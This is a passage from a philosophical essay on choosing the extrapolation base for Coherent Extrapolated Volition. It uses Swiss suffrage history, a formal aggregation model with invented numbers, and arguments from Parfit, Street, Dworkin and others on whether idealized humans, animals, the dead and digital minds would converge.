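The residents could ask someone outside the building to decide, as the women of Innerrhoden did when they went to court. But the residents would first have to agree on whom to ask. If the decision is about an AI that is about to shape everybody's future, everyone has a stake in it, so there may be no outsider to ask.

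The Basel votes of 1954 have the same pattern as the flats. With 45 percent of the men in favour of women's suffrage, an electorate of men chose to remain an electorate of men. If the women's poll had counted equally with the men's vote, about 59 percent would have been in favour, and a mixed electorate would have chosen to be mixed. (Women who didn't care about voting may have been less likely to take part in the poll, so the true figure could have been lower.)

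Seth Baum notices a similar circle in the argument that crowds are wise, so an AI will get better results if it follows the views of many people. The argument needs a standard for "better". If that standard is the views of those same people, the argument only shows that the crowd agrees with itself; otherwise, the designers have had to choose the standard.

Asking voters whether they approve of the rule that decides who can vote can still be useful when they say no. If the owners vote to admit the tenants, it is hard to defend the owners-only meeting by appealing to the owners' judgement. Something similar happened in 1971, when the all-male federal electorate voted to admit women. A vote to keep the rule, like the one in 1959, is much weaker evidence that the rule is fair, since you would expect people who benefit from a rule to keep it whether or not it is fair.

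Approval from people who joined later doesn't settle the matter either. In April 1991 the women of Innerrhoden took part in the Landsgemeinde for the first time. Together with the men, they rejected a proposal to abolish it, according to the Kanton Appenzell Innerrhoden. Opponents of women's suffrage had said in 1959 that it would endanger this tradition. But the women were voting to keep an assembly that now included them, so it would be odd to take their votes as approval of the earlier one that had excluded them.

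### What if every starting point leads to the same place?

The best reply is that stipulating a starting group does no harm if every starting group would reach the same result. Suppose that, after thinking it over, three of the five owners came to believe that everyone should vote. The owners would then admit the tenants by 3 votes to 2. Someone would still have to choose which group voted first, but the residents would end up with the same meeting whichever group it was. Similarly, if idealized humans converged, rival bases made up only of humans would all lead to the same result.

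Swiss history can look like an example. An all-male electorate rejected women's suffrage by two to one, then accepted it by about two to one twelve years later. Switzerland ended up with the same rule as countries that had let women vote decades earlier.

Starting with a male-only electorate still harmed Swiss women, because they had to wait. Men got the federal vote in 1848 and women got it 123 years later, by which time many of the women who had asked for it were dead. An AI might avoid this harm if its designers had it complete the extrapolation before it did anything else, so that nobody had to live under the narrow base while its members decided whom to include.

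The more serious difficulty is that Swiss men did not change their minds on their own. Women argued with them for about a century. In 1929 suffragists submitted a petition with almost 250,000 signatures, about 170,000 of them from women. When the government wanted to make civil defence service compulsory for women in the 1950s, women's organizations objected to new duties without new rights. The government published its proposal for women's suffrage shortly before the civil defence vote. In 1969 about 5,000 people marched on Bern to protest the government's plan to sign the European human rights convention with an exception for women's suffrage. Studer thinks the march helped push the government to act quickly. She also gives weight to changes in work and family life, and to embarrassment at learning that other countries no longer saw Switzerland as a model democracy.

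A defender of a narrow base might say that idealized people wouldn't need any of this, because they would already know whatever a protester could tell them. That may be true, but the votes in Geneva give little reason to think that a group will open itself to outsiders merely because it knows more about them. In 1946, 44 percent of the men who voted there supported women's suffrage in the canton. In 1952 the women's poll showed them that most of the women who took part wanted it. The men voted again in 1953, and support was 43 percent. Learning what the women wanted seems to have made almost no difference, at least in the short run. However, the men of Geneva were not idealized, and a single poll result is much less than CEV would give people to think about.

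The people in CEV's model mature together, so it also matters who they reflect with. If someone in 1959 had extrapolated only Swiss men, growing wiser among themselves, those men might never have had to answer a woman's objections. Designers could include women in the model without giving them a say in the result, but they would have to think of it. Including a pig wouldn't help much, because it can suffer in front of people but can't tell them their argument is bad, and the dead and people not yet born can't be present at all.

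The Swiss votes also don't show that every group of men would eventually have agreed to admit women. The men of Appenzell Innerrhoden were still refusing nineteen years after the federal vote. They might have agreed soon afterwards, since a new proposal to admit women was due to go to the Landsgemeinde, and on 26 November 1990 the cantonal parliament unanimously urged voters to accept it. The court ruled the next day, so we can't know how the men would have voted.

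Suppose the men of Innerrhoden would have said yes. The women would then have got the same vote whether the men or the court decided, but they might still have cared who decided. Emilie Lieberherr, who spoke for the marchers in Bern in 1969, told the crowd that they had not come to beg for their rights but to demand them. She could have said this even if she had known that the men were about to agree, because she was objecting to the idea that the decision was up to the men.

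## What agreement among idealized humans would and would not decide

Agreement among idealized humans could make the choice of base irrelevant to the outcome, depending on which groups are in dispute. A small model lets us work out exactly when it would.

### The model

Let U be the set of candidates, meaning every being somebody proposes to include: living, dead and future humans, animals, and digital minds. A base, B, is any nonempty group of candidates. For each being i in U, e(i) is its idealized ranking, which is how its extrapolated volition would order possible futures. F is the rule that combines the idealized rankings of a base's members, so F(B) is the ranking the AI follows if the designers choose B.

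F could count votes, give more weight to strong wishes, or do something more elaborate. The model assumes only that when all members of B have the same ranking, F(B) is that ranking. If three friends all like pizza best, then curry, then noodles, any sensible way of combining their wishes gives that same order. Coherence as Yudkowsky describes it should also meet this condition, at least when the wishes are clear, because nobody disagrees.

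### Disputes about which humans to include

Let H be the set of all human candidates, and suppose human convergence is true. Then there is one ranking, h, such that e(i) = h for every i in H.

*The first result is that every base made only of humans yields h.* If all the members of a base B are human, they share the ranking h, so F(B) must be h. The choice of humans therefore doesn't affect the result.

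The AI would therefore do the same thing whether the designers extrapolated everyone alive, everyone who has ever lived, or only Fred and Grace. This holds even for bases that few people would call fair, such as men only or a single chief executive. How the designers weighed one person against another would not matter either. As Seth Baum puts it, "Where measurement yields consensus, aggregation is irrelevant." The first result extends his remark to whose views count, provided that all the candidates share the consensus.

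The proof requires the members of B to share h, but it doesn't require them to be human. Yudkowsky thinks that if an AI extrapolated people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease purely as individuals, they might lack the moral and social complexity to want what most people would call rescue. If so, their rankings are not h, human convergence is false, and it matters again whether they are in the base.

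The model also assigns Fred the same idealized ranking in every base, although in CEV his ranking may depend on who matures with him. Two groups could each agree internally but on different rankings, just as two countries can each settle on a different side of the road to drive on. The first result holds only if humans arrive at h whichever other humans they mature with. If designers extrapolated everyone alive and found complete agreement, they still would not know whether a smaller group, maturing by itself, would have agreed on the same ranking.

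### Disputes about who else to include

*The second result is that every base drawn from U yields the same ranking only if all of U share one ranking.* The proof starts with any two candidates, say Fred and a cow. Fred agrees with himself, so a base containing only Fred yields e(Fred). Likewise, a base containing only the cow yields e(cow). If every base yields the same ranking, then e(Fred) = e(cow). The same argument works for any other pair, so all the candidates must share one ranking.

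The reverse is also true. If all of U share a ranking, the first proof works with U in place of H, and every base yields that ranking. So the choice among all possible bases is neutral in effect exactly when universal convergence is true. Human convergence is not enough, because if all humans have the ranking h and one cow has a different ranking, a base containing only one human and a base containing only that cow yield different results.

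The bases people propose are larger than a single cow, and two of them can yield the same result even if their members disagree. For example, adding animals to a base of humans might change nothing because the animals are indifferent between the futures in question, because they have too little weight to change the outcome, or because their preferences cancel out, as those of foxes and rabbits might. The second result shows only that agreement among humans can't guarantee that adding animals would change nothing. To find out whether it would change what the AI does, the designers would need to know what the animals would want and how much weight F gives them.

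### Eight billion humans and 80 billion animals

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on that weight. Suppose the AI has to choose between two futures. In X, people build over most of the wild land, and in Y, they leave much of it to the animals. Each of the 8 billion humans, once idealized, values X at 1 and Y at 0.6. Each of the 80 billion animals values X at 0 and Y at 1.

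Let F add up these values and choose the future with the higher total. This rule meets the model's condition, because a future that everyone values more than another has a higher total. In a humans-only base, X gets 8 billion and Y gets 4.8 billion, so the AI chooses X.

Now add the animals, and let w be the weight of an animal's wishes compared with a human's. The animals add nothing to X and 80w billion to Y. In billions, Y wins if

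4.8 + 80w > 8,

which means that w is greater than 0.04.

| Base | Total for X (billions) | Total for Y (billions) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 8 | 4.8 | X |
| Humans and animals, w = 0.01 | 8 | 5.6 | X |
| Humans and animals, w = 0.04 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| Humans and animals, w = 0.1 | 8 | 12.8 | Y |
| Humans and animals, w = 1 | 8 | 84.8 | Y |

The humans agree completely in every row, but the choice flips to Y as soon as one human counts for fewer than 25 animals.

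The designers can't infer the right weight for animals' wishes from the humans' agreement. They could ask the idealized humans, but then the humans would be deciding their own share of power. Baum points out that the argument for giving animals less of a vote because humans are more cognitively sophisticated would also give humans less of a vote than a superintelligent AI. The weight also depends on how the designers compare the strength of a cow's wish with the strength of a person's. If they measured animals' wishes on a scale from 0 to 10 and humans' on a scale from 0 to 1, the choice would change at a weight of 0.004.

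A different rule would move the threshold again. Yudkowsky thinks it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. Suppose the AI acts only if the total preference for a future is at least twice the total preference against it (the factor of two is made up). Each human prefers X by 0.4, for a total of 3.2 billion, and the animals prefer Y by 80w billion. The AI would choose X if w were 0.02 or less, and Y if w were 0.08 or more. In between, it would do neither. Animals with a weight of 0.03 could therefore block X, though they would lose to the humans if the AI added up everyone's values.

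### What the humans agree on

Suppose instead that reflection makes humans care more about animals, so that they all value X at 0.5 and Y at 0.9. They agree with one another exactly as much as before, but a humans-only base now gives X a total of 4 billion and Y a total of 7.2 billion, so the AI chooses Y. Adding the animals only increases Y's lead, so the AI chooses Y with either base, whatever an animal's weight is.

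Complete human agreement does nothing for the animals in the first case, while in the second the animals get the future they want without having a say. The outcome therefore depends on what the humans agree on. Each human originally preferred X by 0.4, so concern for animals has to shift that comparison by more than 0.4 to change the humans' choice. In the second case the shift is 0.8. If it had been only 0.3, the humans would all have cared about animals and the AI would still have built over the wild land.

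Under Yudkowsky's plan, humans could also enlarge the base. Suppose the humans in the first case consider giving animals a say with a weight of 0.1. They are well informed, so they can see that this would lead to Y. If they care only about which future comes about, they will refuse, because they prefer X. They will agree only if they value the animals' having a say for its own sake, and value it at more than the 0.4 that each of them would lose. Something like this is possible, since a Swiss man in 1971 could vote for women's suffrage knowing that women would sometimes help to outvote him.

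In the second case, the humans would lose nothing on this question by admitting the animals, but the AI would choose Y even without them. So if people can foresee the results, their power to enlarge the base changes the choice between X and Y only if they think that animals should have a say even when the animals will use it against them. That attitude is more demanding than caring about animals' welfare. Anyone who relies on humans to correct a mistaken exclusion is assuming that idealized humans would have this attitude, or else would care so much about animals that the exclusion makes no difference.

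### Wanting the same kind of thing

Humans and animals all want to flourish, but sharing that kind of wish need not lead them to rank outcomes the same way. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant recalls a pledge that King Francis I of France made to the Emperor Charles V: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also." Both wanted Milan. Kant's point is that when each person pursues his own welfare, people's wills do not have the same object. Their aims may happen to fit together, but he thinks an accidental fit is no basis for a universal law.

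In the model, e(i) ranks futures, and "Francis holds Milan" describes the same future whoever says it. Francis ranks that future first, while Charles ranks it well below the one in which Charles holds Milan. The two kings seem to agree only because each states his wish without naming himself.

Yudkowsky has a character called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. If every idealized human were like Dennis, each would claim the world for himself and rank the futures differently, so it would matter enormously who was in the base. Yudkowsky tells people who speak up for Dennis that he will delete their names from any advice they give him, and asks what general policy they would then recommend. This may help people agree on a procedure, but it would not give Dennis the same ranking as anybody else.

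People who agree about morality can still rank futures differently. Philosophers call a reason *agent-relative* if a full statement of it has to refer to the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of having a reason to make a phone call because it would make your friend happy. Egoism is agent-relative, while utilitarianism is agent-neutral, because on that view everyone should promote the same total well-being.

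Suppose Anna and Ben both believe, after any amount of reflection, that parents should put their own children first. Anna's daughter and Ben's son are ill, and there is only enough medicine for one of them. Anna prefers that her daughter get it, and Ben prefers that his son get it. They have the same moral theory, but a base containing only Anna would yield a different result from one containing only Ben. Human convergence therefore requires more than agreement on moral principles. Everyone could accept the same agent-relative principles and the first result would still not apply.

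A defender of the humans-only base might reply that a superintelligence could make enough medicine for both children. People with such wishes may not need to agree if the AI can satisfy them all. Let Z be a future in which Anna, Ben and every animal flourish. If each of them cares only about flourishing, none prefers another future to Z. An AI that extrapolated all of them would therefore have good reason to choose Z.

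But if Anna cared only about her own flourishing, she would be just as happy with a future in which she does well and the animals starve. With only Anna in the base, that future would tie with Z, and what happened to the animals would depend on how F broke the tie. Even when everyone's wishes are compatible, beings outside the base are safe only if someone inside it cares about them or the designers build in a tie-breaker that protects them.

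### Counting the same interest twice

The humans in the numerical example value X at 0.5 and Y at 0.9 partly because they care about animals. If the animals are also in the base, their interests count once through their own wishes and again through the humans' concern.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a similar problem in 1976, in an article on law school admissions in The New York Review of Books. He considered how a law school might have defended racial segregation on the grounds that it satisfied people's preferences better overall. He distinguished *personal* preferences, which are about what you get yourself, from *external* preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant may want segregation because it improves his own chances of a place, or because he has contempt for black people. Dworkin thought that if external preferences change the outcome, the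 decision does not treat black applicants as equals.

Dworkin thought well-meaning external preferences caused trouble too. In his example, a town can afford a swimming pool or a theatre but not both, and some people who don't swim want the pool because they admire athletes. He calls counting their wish "a form of double counting", because each swimmer benefits from their own preference and also from that of somebody who likes to see them swim. Whether people get what they want then depends partly on how much others like them.

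H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected in a 1979 essay, reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992), that the swimmer's and the neighbour's preferences each count once, and that leaving out the neighbour's would be "undercounting". He gives the example of the 1967 reform of English law on homosexual relationships, where heterosexuals who had nothing to gain may have tipped the balance in favour of reform. Hart asks how the people who lost could complain that counting those heterosexuals was unfair.

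Hart seems right that nobody in these examples votes twice. But humans' concern for animals can still give an animal more weight than the designers intended. In the example, this concern shifts each human's comparison by 0.8, or 6.4 billion altogether, which has the same effect as giving each of the 80 billion animals 0.08 of extra weight. Designers who thought an animal should count for 0.01 of a human would in effect have given it 0.09, and the AI would choose Y where they might have expected X. With an intended weight of 0.1, the AI would choose Y with or without the humans' concern. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994), a paper on Dworkin's argument, treats "double-valuing" a preference as a moral inconsistency in itself, and its effect on the total as a further question.

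Real people would not care about all animals equally. They are fond of dogs and disgusted by rats, so a dog would have its own influence plus a good deal of support from humans, while human dislike might count against a rat. Dworkin points out that the targets of hostile preferences may be unable to develop preferences that offset them. Giving each member a fixed share of influence, as Arbital's version of CEV does, would limit the problem, since Anna would have to use part of her share to help the dogs. But the dogs would still have their own shares plus part of hers.

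None of this could change the result in a humans-only base if idealized humans all wanted the same thing, h, because the AI would still get h if it counted h more than once. Double counting becomes a practical problem when the base includes beings who want different things.

Dworkin's remedy is to count only personal preferences. This might suit a base that contains everyone the AI affects, but a base of only humans would leave animals unprotected, because they would have no say and the AI would ignore humans' concern for them. If the humans went back to valuing X at 1 and Y at 0.6, the AI would choose X. Whether the AI should count people's concern for others therefore depends on whether those others are already in the base.

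The remedy would also be hard to carry out. Dworkin admits that personal and external preferences can be so mixed that no practical test will separate them. A woman may want her dog to live a long time both because she cares about the dog and because she would be lonely without it. An AI that counted only personal preferences would have to work out how strongly she would want the dog to live if she cared only about avoiding loneliness.

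## Why idealized humans might agree, and whether other minds would too

To guess whether a cow or a computer program would agree with idealized humans, we need to know why the humans would agree with each other. If everyone in a class gives the same answer to a sum, they may all have worked it out correctly, or they may have copied from one another. A pupil at another school would probably give the same answer only in the first case. The cause of the agreement matters because the choice among all possible bases makes a difference unless every candidate for inclusion would agree.

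Idealized humans might agree because there are moral reasons that any good reasoner would accept, because humans have similar minds, or because they have influenced one another. If only one of these causes were at work, agreement would probably extend this far:

| Cause of agreement | Past humans | Future humans | Animals | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons any reasoner would accept | Yes | Yes | Only if idealization turns them into reasoners | Yes, if they can reason |
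| A shared human psychology | Mostly | Until people change their own nature | Partly, in species with similar instincts | Copies of human brains, at first |
| Social influence and common history | Only if they share the history or join the discussion | Only if the influence lasts | Hardly at all | Perhaps, if they learn from humans |

### Reasons that any reasoner would accept

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argues that fully rational people would come to want the same things. Hassan explains in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (2019) that Smith reasons partly from history. People once disagreed about workers' rights, women's rights and democracy as stubbornly as they disagree about other things now, and moral argument helped to end those disputes. Smith infers that argument would end most of today's disputes too if everyone were fully rational.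 He thinks the best explanation for this agreement is that people are discovering moral truths, which are far from obvious but could in principle be worked out by anyone through thinking.

If Smith is right, the agreement would include more than living humans, since he writes of "fully rational creatures" in general. An ancient Athenian who kept slaves would reject slavery after enough reflection, and so would someone born a thousand years from now. So would a digital mind that could follow the arguments, whatever its makers wanted. A cow can't follow an argument, so the designers would have to give the idealized cow the ability to reason. It might then agree with everyone else, but it would be so unlike the original cow that you could doubt whether its volition was still the cow's.

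Derek Parfit makes a similar prediction in *On What Matters* (2011). He thinks people can recognize some truths about what matters by intuition. But if others disagreed with us even under ideal conditions, we would have to believe that we had this ability and they didn't, and Parfit asks, "How could we be so special?" He therefore defends what he calls the Convergence Claim, which Janaway quotes in *Attitudes to suffering*. Parfit predicts that if everyone knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and was free of distorting influences, "we would have similar normative beliefs", which are beliefs about what is good or bad and what people have reason to do.

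This is weaker than human convergence, because similar beliefs can still differ in ways that matter, and in another version Parfit says only that "nearly all" of us would have them. He also predicts what people would believe, while an extrapolation base combines what they would want. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss two views of how moral belief affects motivation. On one view, if you believe that stealing is wrong, you are at least somewhat more averse to stealing. On the other, you could sincerely believe it and be no less inclined to steal. If the second view is right, idealized humans could agree on every moral question and still rank futures differently.

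Parfit also accepts that there could be beings whose moral beliefs would stay very different from ours even under ideal conditions. His answer, quoted in Chappell's *Knowing What Matters* (2012), is that if we have an ability, "it is no objection that we might have lacked this ability". He worries instead about disagreement with people who actually exist. Chappell thinks this distinction is a mistake, because if it is reasonable to trust our own view over that of an imaginary being who thinks pain is good, it should be just as reasonable after we meet one. But whether such a being exists matters a great deal for the choice of base, because only a real being could have a say, and engineers might build one.

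Parfit defends his prediction partly by arguing that three rival traditions in ethics, when he states each in its best form, agree about which actions are wrong. These are the Kantian tradition, consequentialism (which judges rules by their results) and contractualism (which looks for principles that everyone could accept). In his metaphor, their supporters are climbing the same mountain on different sides. Mark Schroeder objects, in his review *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, that Parfit has to change the Kantian theory and rely on assumptions that Kantians reject. Agreement between the revised theories therefore doesn't show that Kantians and consequentialists have no deep disagreement. Idealized Kantians might come to accept Parfit's assumptions, but that is part of what he is predicting, so he can't also use it as evidence.

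Parfit thinks people already agree that suffering is bad for the person who suffers. Nietzsche is a difficult case for this claim because he despised the wish to abolish suffering and credited suffering with every improvement in humanity so far. Parfit replies that Nietzsche contradicted himself, that some of his claims were not sane, and that the need to come to terms with his own suffering distorted his thinking. Janaway finds these replies unconvincing. On his reading, Nietzsche thinks people have reason to want suffering that they can make meaningful by growing through it, and reason not to want suffering that stays meaningless. This is a considered view that more facts would not obviously refute. If it survived idealization, even two humans, Nietzsche and Parfit, might rank a future without any suffering very differently.

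### Coherent minds with different starting values

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that minds with different starting values could reason perfectly and still end up with different values. One of her examples is an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. If he enjoys torturing people because it hurts them, telling him that it hurts won't change his mind. Another example is someone whose main aim in life is to count blades of grass. Such people needn't be wrong about any ordinary fact or contradict themselves.

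Better reasoning might still get rid of some strange values. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. In one version, which Chappell discusses in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the man's preferences change at midnight, and he spends Tuesday regretting his choice. Street points out that this man is effectively in conflict with himself. Reflection might lead him to resolve that conflict. But if he still doesn't mind the agony when Tuesday comes, he has no inner conflict to resolve.

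Street uses cases like these against moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. In a 2006 paper, she argues that evolution has deeply shaped what humans value and that realists can't account for this. If moral truth does not depend on what we value, evolution could have led us to it only by a striking coincidence. She later compares a realist to someone who feels sure of having won the lottery, because the realist insists, without independent evidence, that ours is the correct set of values among many coherent ones. On Street's own view, what a person has reason to do depends on that person's deepest commitments, worked out consistently. People who started with similar commitments would then agree, but Caligula would not agree with them.

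Chappell replies that the comparison fails. A random process gives every lottery ticket the same chance of winning, but no such process picked the moral truths, so we can think it far more likely that pain is bad than that it is good. Chappell compares a being who thinks pain is good with someone who takes every past sunrise as evidence that the sun won't rise tomorrow. This person may be consistent, and we have no neutral argument that would persuade him, but hardly anyone worries that he might be right. Chappell concludes that some minds are better suited than others to seeing the truth, and that we can be glad to have one of them.

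This seems a good answer to the lottery argument, but it doesn't support universal convergence. Chappell agrees with Street that coherent minds could keep values very different from ours, and adds only that those values would be mistaken. He also accepts that no purely procedural test could identify the right values. Idealization in CEV is mostly procedural, since it gives a being more facts, better reasoning and more self-knowledge. So even if torture is objectively wrong, an idealized Caligula might still want it. The designers could correct him by building the right moral sense into the idealization, but they would first have to decide which moral sense was right.

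Moral truths would lead all minds to agree only if anyone who reasons well could find them and would want to act on them. Some followers of Kant, such as Christine Korsgaard, believe something close to this. They hold that anybody who acts for reasons is already committed to basic moral principles, so Caligula must have made a mistake in his reasoning. Street denies this, and so do realists who share Chappell's view.

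### A shared human psychology

Even if there are no such reasons, idealized humans might agree because they start out alike. People who lived ten thousand years ago had much the same instincts and emotions as people today, so such agreement should include most of the dead, as well as future people as long as they stay much the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that with advanced technology some people would remain basically human, while others would enhance their bodies or move their minds onto computers and then alter themselves in many different ways.

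Other species share some of our psychology. Chappell suggests that sympathy is more likely to evolve in social animals that gain a lot from cooperation and have to invest heavily in their young. An idealized elephant might therefore care about some of the things we care about, though it is hard to see why it would rank all possible futures as we do. A digital copy of a human brain would begin with human values, but a digital mind that engineers designed from scratch could begin with almost any values.

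MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a shared psychology would be enough to make even humans agree. They think people are unlikely to reach "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", in which most people with power come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about.

One reason is that much of today's agreement is about things that are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose Anna thinks all that matters in a life is how pleasant it feels, and Ben thinks what matters is getting what you want. Despite this disagreement, they can both support a new hospital, because healthy people tend to have more pleasure and get more of what they want. But if technology becomes powerful enough that health is no longer a problem, Anna may want to fill the world with beings in constant, featureless bliss. Ben may think these beings' lives are worth very little, because they would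 have hardly any wishes left to satisfy.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even small differences in direction will have taken them far apart. If reflection is at least partly a random walk, the similarity of people's views today is weak evidence that their idealized views would be similar.

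The comparison doesn't show that reflection works this way. Walkers who all go downhill in the same valley will meet at the river, however far away it is. We need to know whether human nature would lead idealized people toward the same answers to the questions they would face.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that idealized humans would not agree on many questions, at least if moral realism is false. Suppose Anna and Ben both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or machines produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, out of a vast range that includes many nobody has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such open choices "free parameters". If there is no fact about the right answer, and human instincts evolved without any of these new experiences, it would be remarkable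 if Anna and Ben made the same choices. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to "two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack".

People can also reflect in different ways. Anna may trust her intuitions about particular cases, while Ben gives his up whenever they conflict with a simple theory. They may also differ in how far they are willing to move from their present wishes. Designers could make everyone reflect in the same way, which might produce more agreement. But the agreement would then come partly from the designers' choice of method, and Anna could object that she would have reached a different conclusion by her own method.

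MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect many people to ignore the results of reflection. If you suspected that after countless years of thought you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. This is a serious obstacle if people run the future themselves, but less of one for CEV, because the AI acts on the extrapolated wish whether or not the present person is moved by it. That makes agreement easier to reach, but people may feel that the wishes the AI follows are no longer theirs.

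These arguments are compatible with nearly all humans agreeing that they would rather not be turned into paperclips, and that may be enough for an AI to act on. But the choice of which humans to include would make no difference only if idealized humans also agreed about which kinds of bliss are best, and a shared psychology seems unlikely to produce that much agreement.

### Social influence and common history

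In CEV, the models of people mature together, so they might agree partly because they have influenced one another.

Influence can produce agreement without making anyone more likely to be right. Hassan describes an experiment from the 1930s in which the psychologist M. A. Sherif showed people in a dark room a stationary spot of light that seemed to move. At first they saw very different movements, but when they had to describe them in front of a group, their judgements came closer together. Hassan suggests that they were afraid of standing out, and that this fear may be stronger in morality, because people care so much about whether others think them good. He adds that audiences are swayed by skilful or good-looking speakers, and that people who lose an argument may have been in no position to object.

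This is a problem for anyone who treats past agreement as evidence of moral truth. The philosopher Michael Huemer, for example, points to a long trend against slavery, torture and conquest, and thinks the simplest explanation is that liberal values are correct. Hassan replies that we would have to study the history to learn why people changed their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Mormon Church as an example of how pressure to conform can eventually change what people believe. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, after intense pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. They also suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had had the industrial revolution, and more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War.

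None of this proves that people have converged on the wrong views. Britain pressed other countries to give up the slave trade, and they were right to give it up whatever their motives. It is hard to say how much of Swiss men's change of mind on women's suffrage was due to argument and how much to pressure. Hassan claims only that we can't tell from agreement alone whether argument or pressure produced it.

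Mutual influence is the least helpful cause of agreement for choosing a base, because a different group of idealized humans might have influenced one another into agreeing on something else. If designers included the dead in the same model as the living, the dead might come to agree with the living, but the ancient Greeks could settle on values of their own if designers extrapolated them separately. This kind of influence would hardly affect cows, since they don't care whether others approve of their views.

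It is less clear whether digital minds would agree. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues note in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that the most powerful AI systems of the time had all learned by imitating human language on a huge scale. Such a system has no human body or human ancestors, but it has absorbed a good deal of human history and so might share many of our norms. However, it could learn what people approve of without wanting it.

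Even humans who share norms may have different aims. Leibo and colleagues reject the idea, which they link to Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, that people in a society share one deep objective and disagree only because they misunderstand something. They think people get along without sharing objectives, because they have ways to resolve conflicts, including norms that they maintain by showing approval and disapproval. Two neighbours may both keep the noise down after eleven even though one loves parties and the other loves silence. If idealization worked out what each would want without the other's disapproval, they might no longer agree.

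Designers therefore have to decide which influences to keep. Parfit's Convergence Claim rules out distorting influences, which presumably include fear of the majority. If the designers remove that fear, they may lose some of the agreement. If they keep it, a dissenter can say that people agree only because the designers left them under pressure to agree.

### Could agreement stop at humans?

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three possibilities: there may be almost no convergence between any beings with different preferences; humans may generally converge with one another, but not with aliens or AIs; or a reasonably large share of humans, aliens and AIs may all converge. The second is a common view, but they think it less likely than the other two. If the shared parts of human psychology are too weak to make different humans converge, the convergence would have to come from something else,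 such as very strong arguments or something in the nature of good experiences that anyone who had them would recognize. That might lead aliens or AIs to converge with humans too.

This is a problem for Yudkowsky's case for a humans-only base. His correction argument works best if idealized humans agree, while his strange-wishes argument assumes that idealized animals might want something horrifying. Both can be true only if agreement extends to nearly all humans but not to animals. Yudkowsky doesn't need complete agreement, because it would be enough if most idealized humans wanted to protect animals. But he still needs humans to be much closer to one another than to everything else, on questions they have hardly begun to think about.

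If instead every candidate would converge, the disputes about the base would lose their practical importance, and starting with humans would need no special defence. Designers might do so because they understand human brains better than cows' brains. But they could no longer object that the cows' wishes would be strange, because the cows would want what everyone else wanted. The cause that could produce this convergence, a set of reasons that any mind would accept and act on, is the one that philosophers dispute most. Street thinks there are hardly any such reasons, and Chappell's defence of moral truth doesn't require them.

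MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless think people should act mostly as if broad convergence were true, because they could do more good if it is. They imagine someone with a billionth of the world's power. If nobody's values converge, this person might spend a lifetime becoming a hundred times more powerful and gain only about a millionth of the future's possible value, as judged by their own values. If values converge broadly, the same person could do better by raising humanity's chance of survival by more than one in a hundred thousand, which MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as achievable.

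This may be sensible advice about how to spend a career, but it doesn't make broad convergence any more likely. It would also be risky advice for designers choosing a base. If they assumed that all minds would agree, extrapolated only humans and turned out to be wrong, the beings they had left out would suffer most of the harm.

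## The dead

Of the disputes about who counts, agreement among idealized humans comes closest to settling the one about the dead. The dead were human, and an AI cannot change how many of them there were or what they were like. If everyone who has ever lived would rank futures the same way once idealized, adding the dead to a base of living people would not change the result. But the agreement would have to include people from very different times, and designers have few ways to check whether it does.

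### Good and Szilard

On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers why the base shouldn't include everyone who has died. Some of the dead contributed, so designers can't exclude them all for having contributed nothing. His example is I. J. Good, the British mathematician who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". The risk of strange wishes is also a weak reason to exclude the dead, since Yudkowsky thinks they are less likely than animals or extraterrestrials to want something alien.

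He therefore falls back on arguing that people can easily settle on "everyone still alive" as the boundary. If it would be fair to give a say to the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, a supermajority of living people's extrapolated volitions can add him. If they don't, Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us".

If the living and the dead disagree, the living have to consider how many of the dead to admit. Eight billion living people would lose almost none of their share by adding one dead physicist, so they might include him as an honour. But if they gave equal shares to 100 billion dead people, the living would keep only about 7 percent. They would probably find it much easier to admit a few famous dead people than all the others.

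The dead could also use such a large share to block what the living wanted. CEV acts only where wishes cohere, so the dead could do this without agreeing on an alternative. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky asks whether the past should "have a veto over the future". He is thinking of programmers who might stop the AI's plans after looking at them, but equal shares for the dead would come close to such a veto. The idealized dead would hold it, though, and they might be very different from the people who actually lived.

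### The Greeks who peeked

In the second part of Yudkowsky's thought experiment on Arbital, the ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence don't program in their love of glorious deaths in battle. They build a CEV instead and look at the result before letting the AI act on it. They are horrified to see a future without glorious deaths. They could avoid the temptation to interfere by not looking, but then they might miss a mistake that turns their world into paperclips.

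The Greeks' horror doesn't show that their idealized selves would disagree with ours, because the Greeks who look at the result still have all their old beliefs. Yudkowsky similarly imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. Better information would remove an abolitionist's disgust if it depended on false beliefs about black people. Otherwise, it might disappear only if he wished he were free of it.

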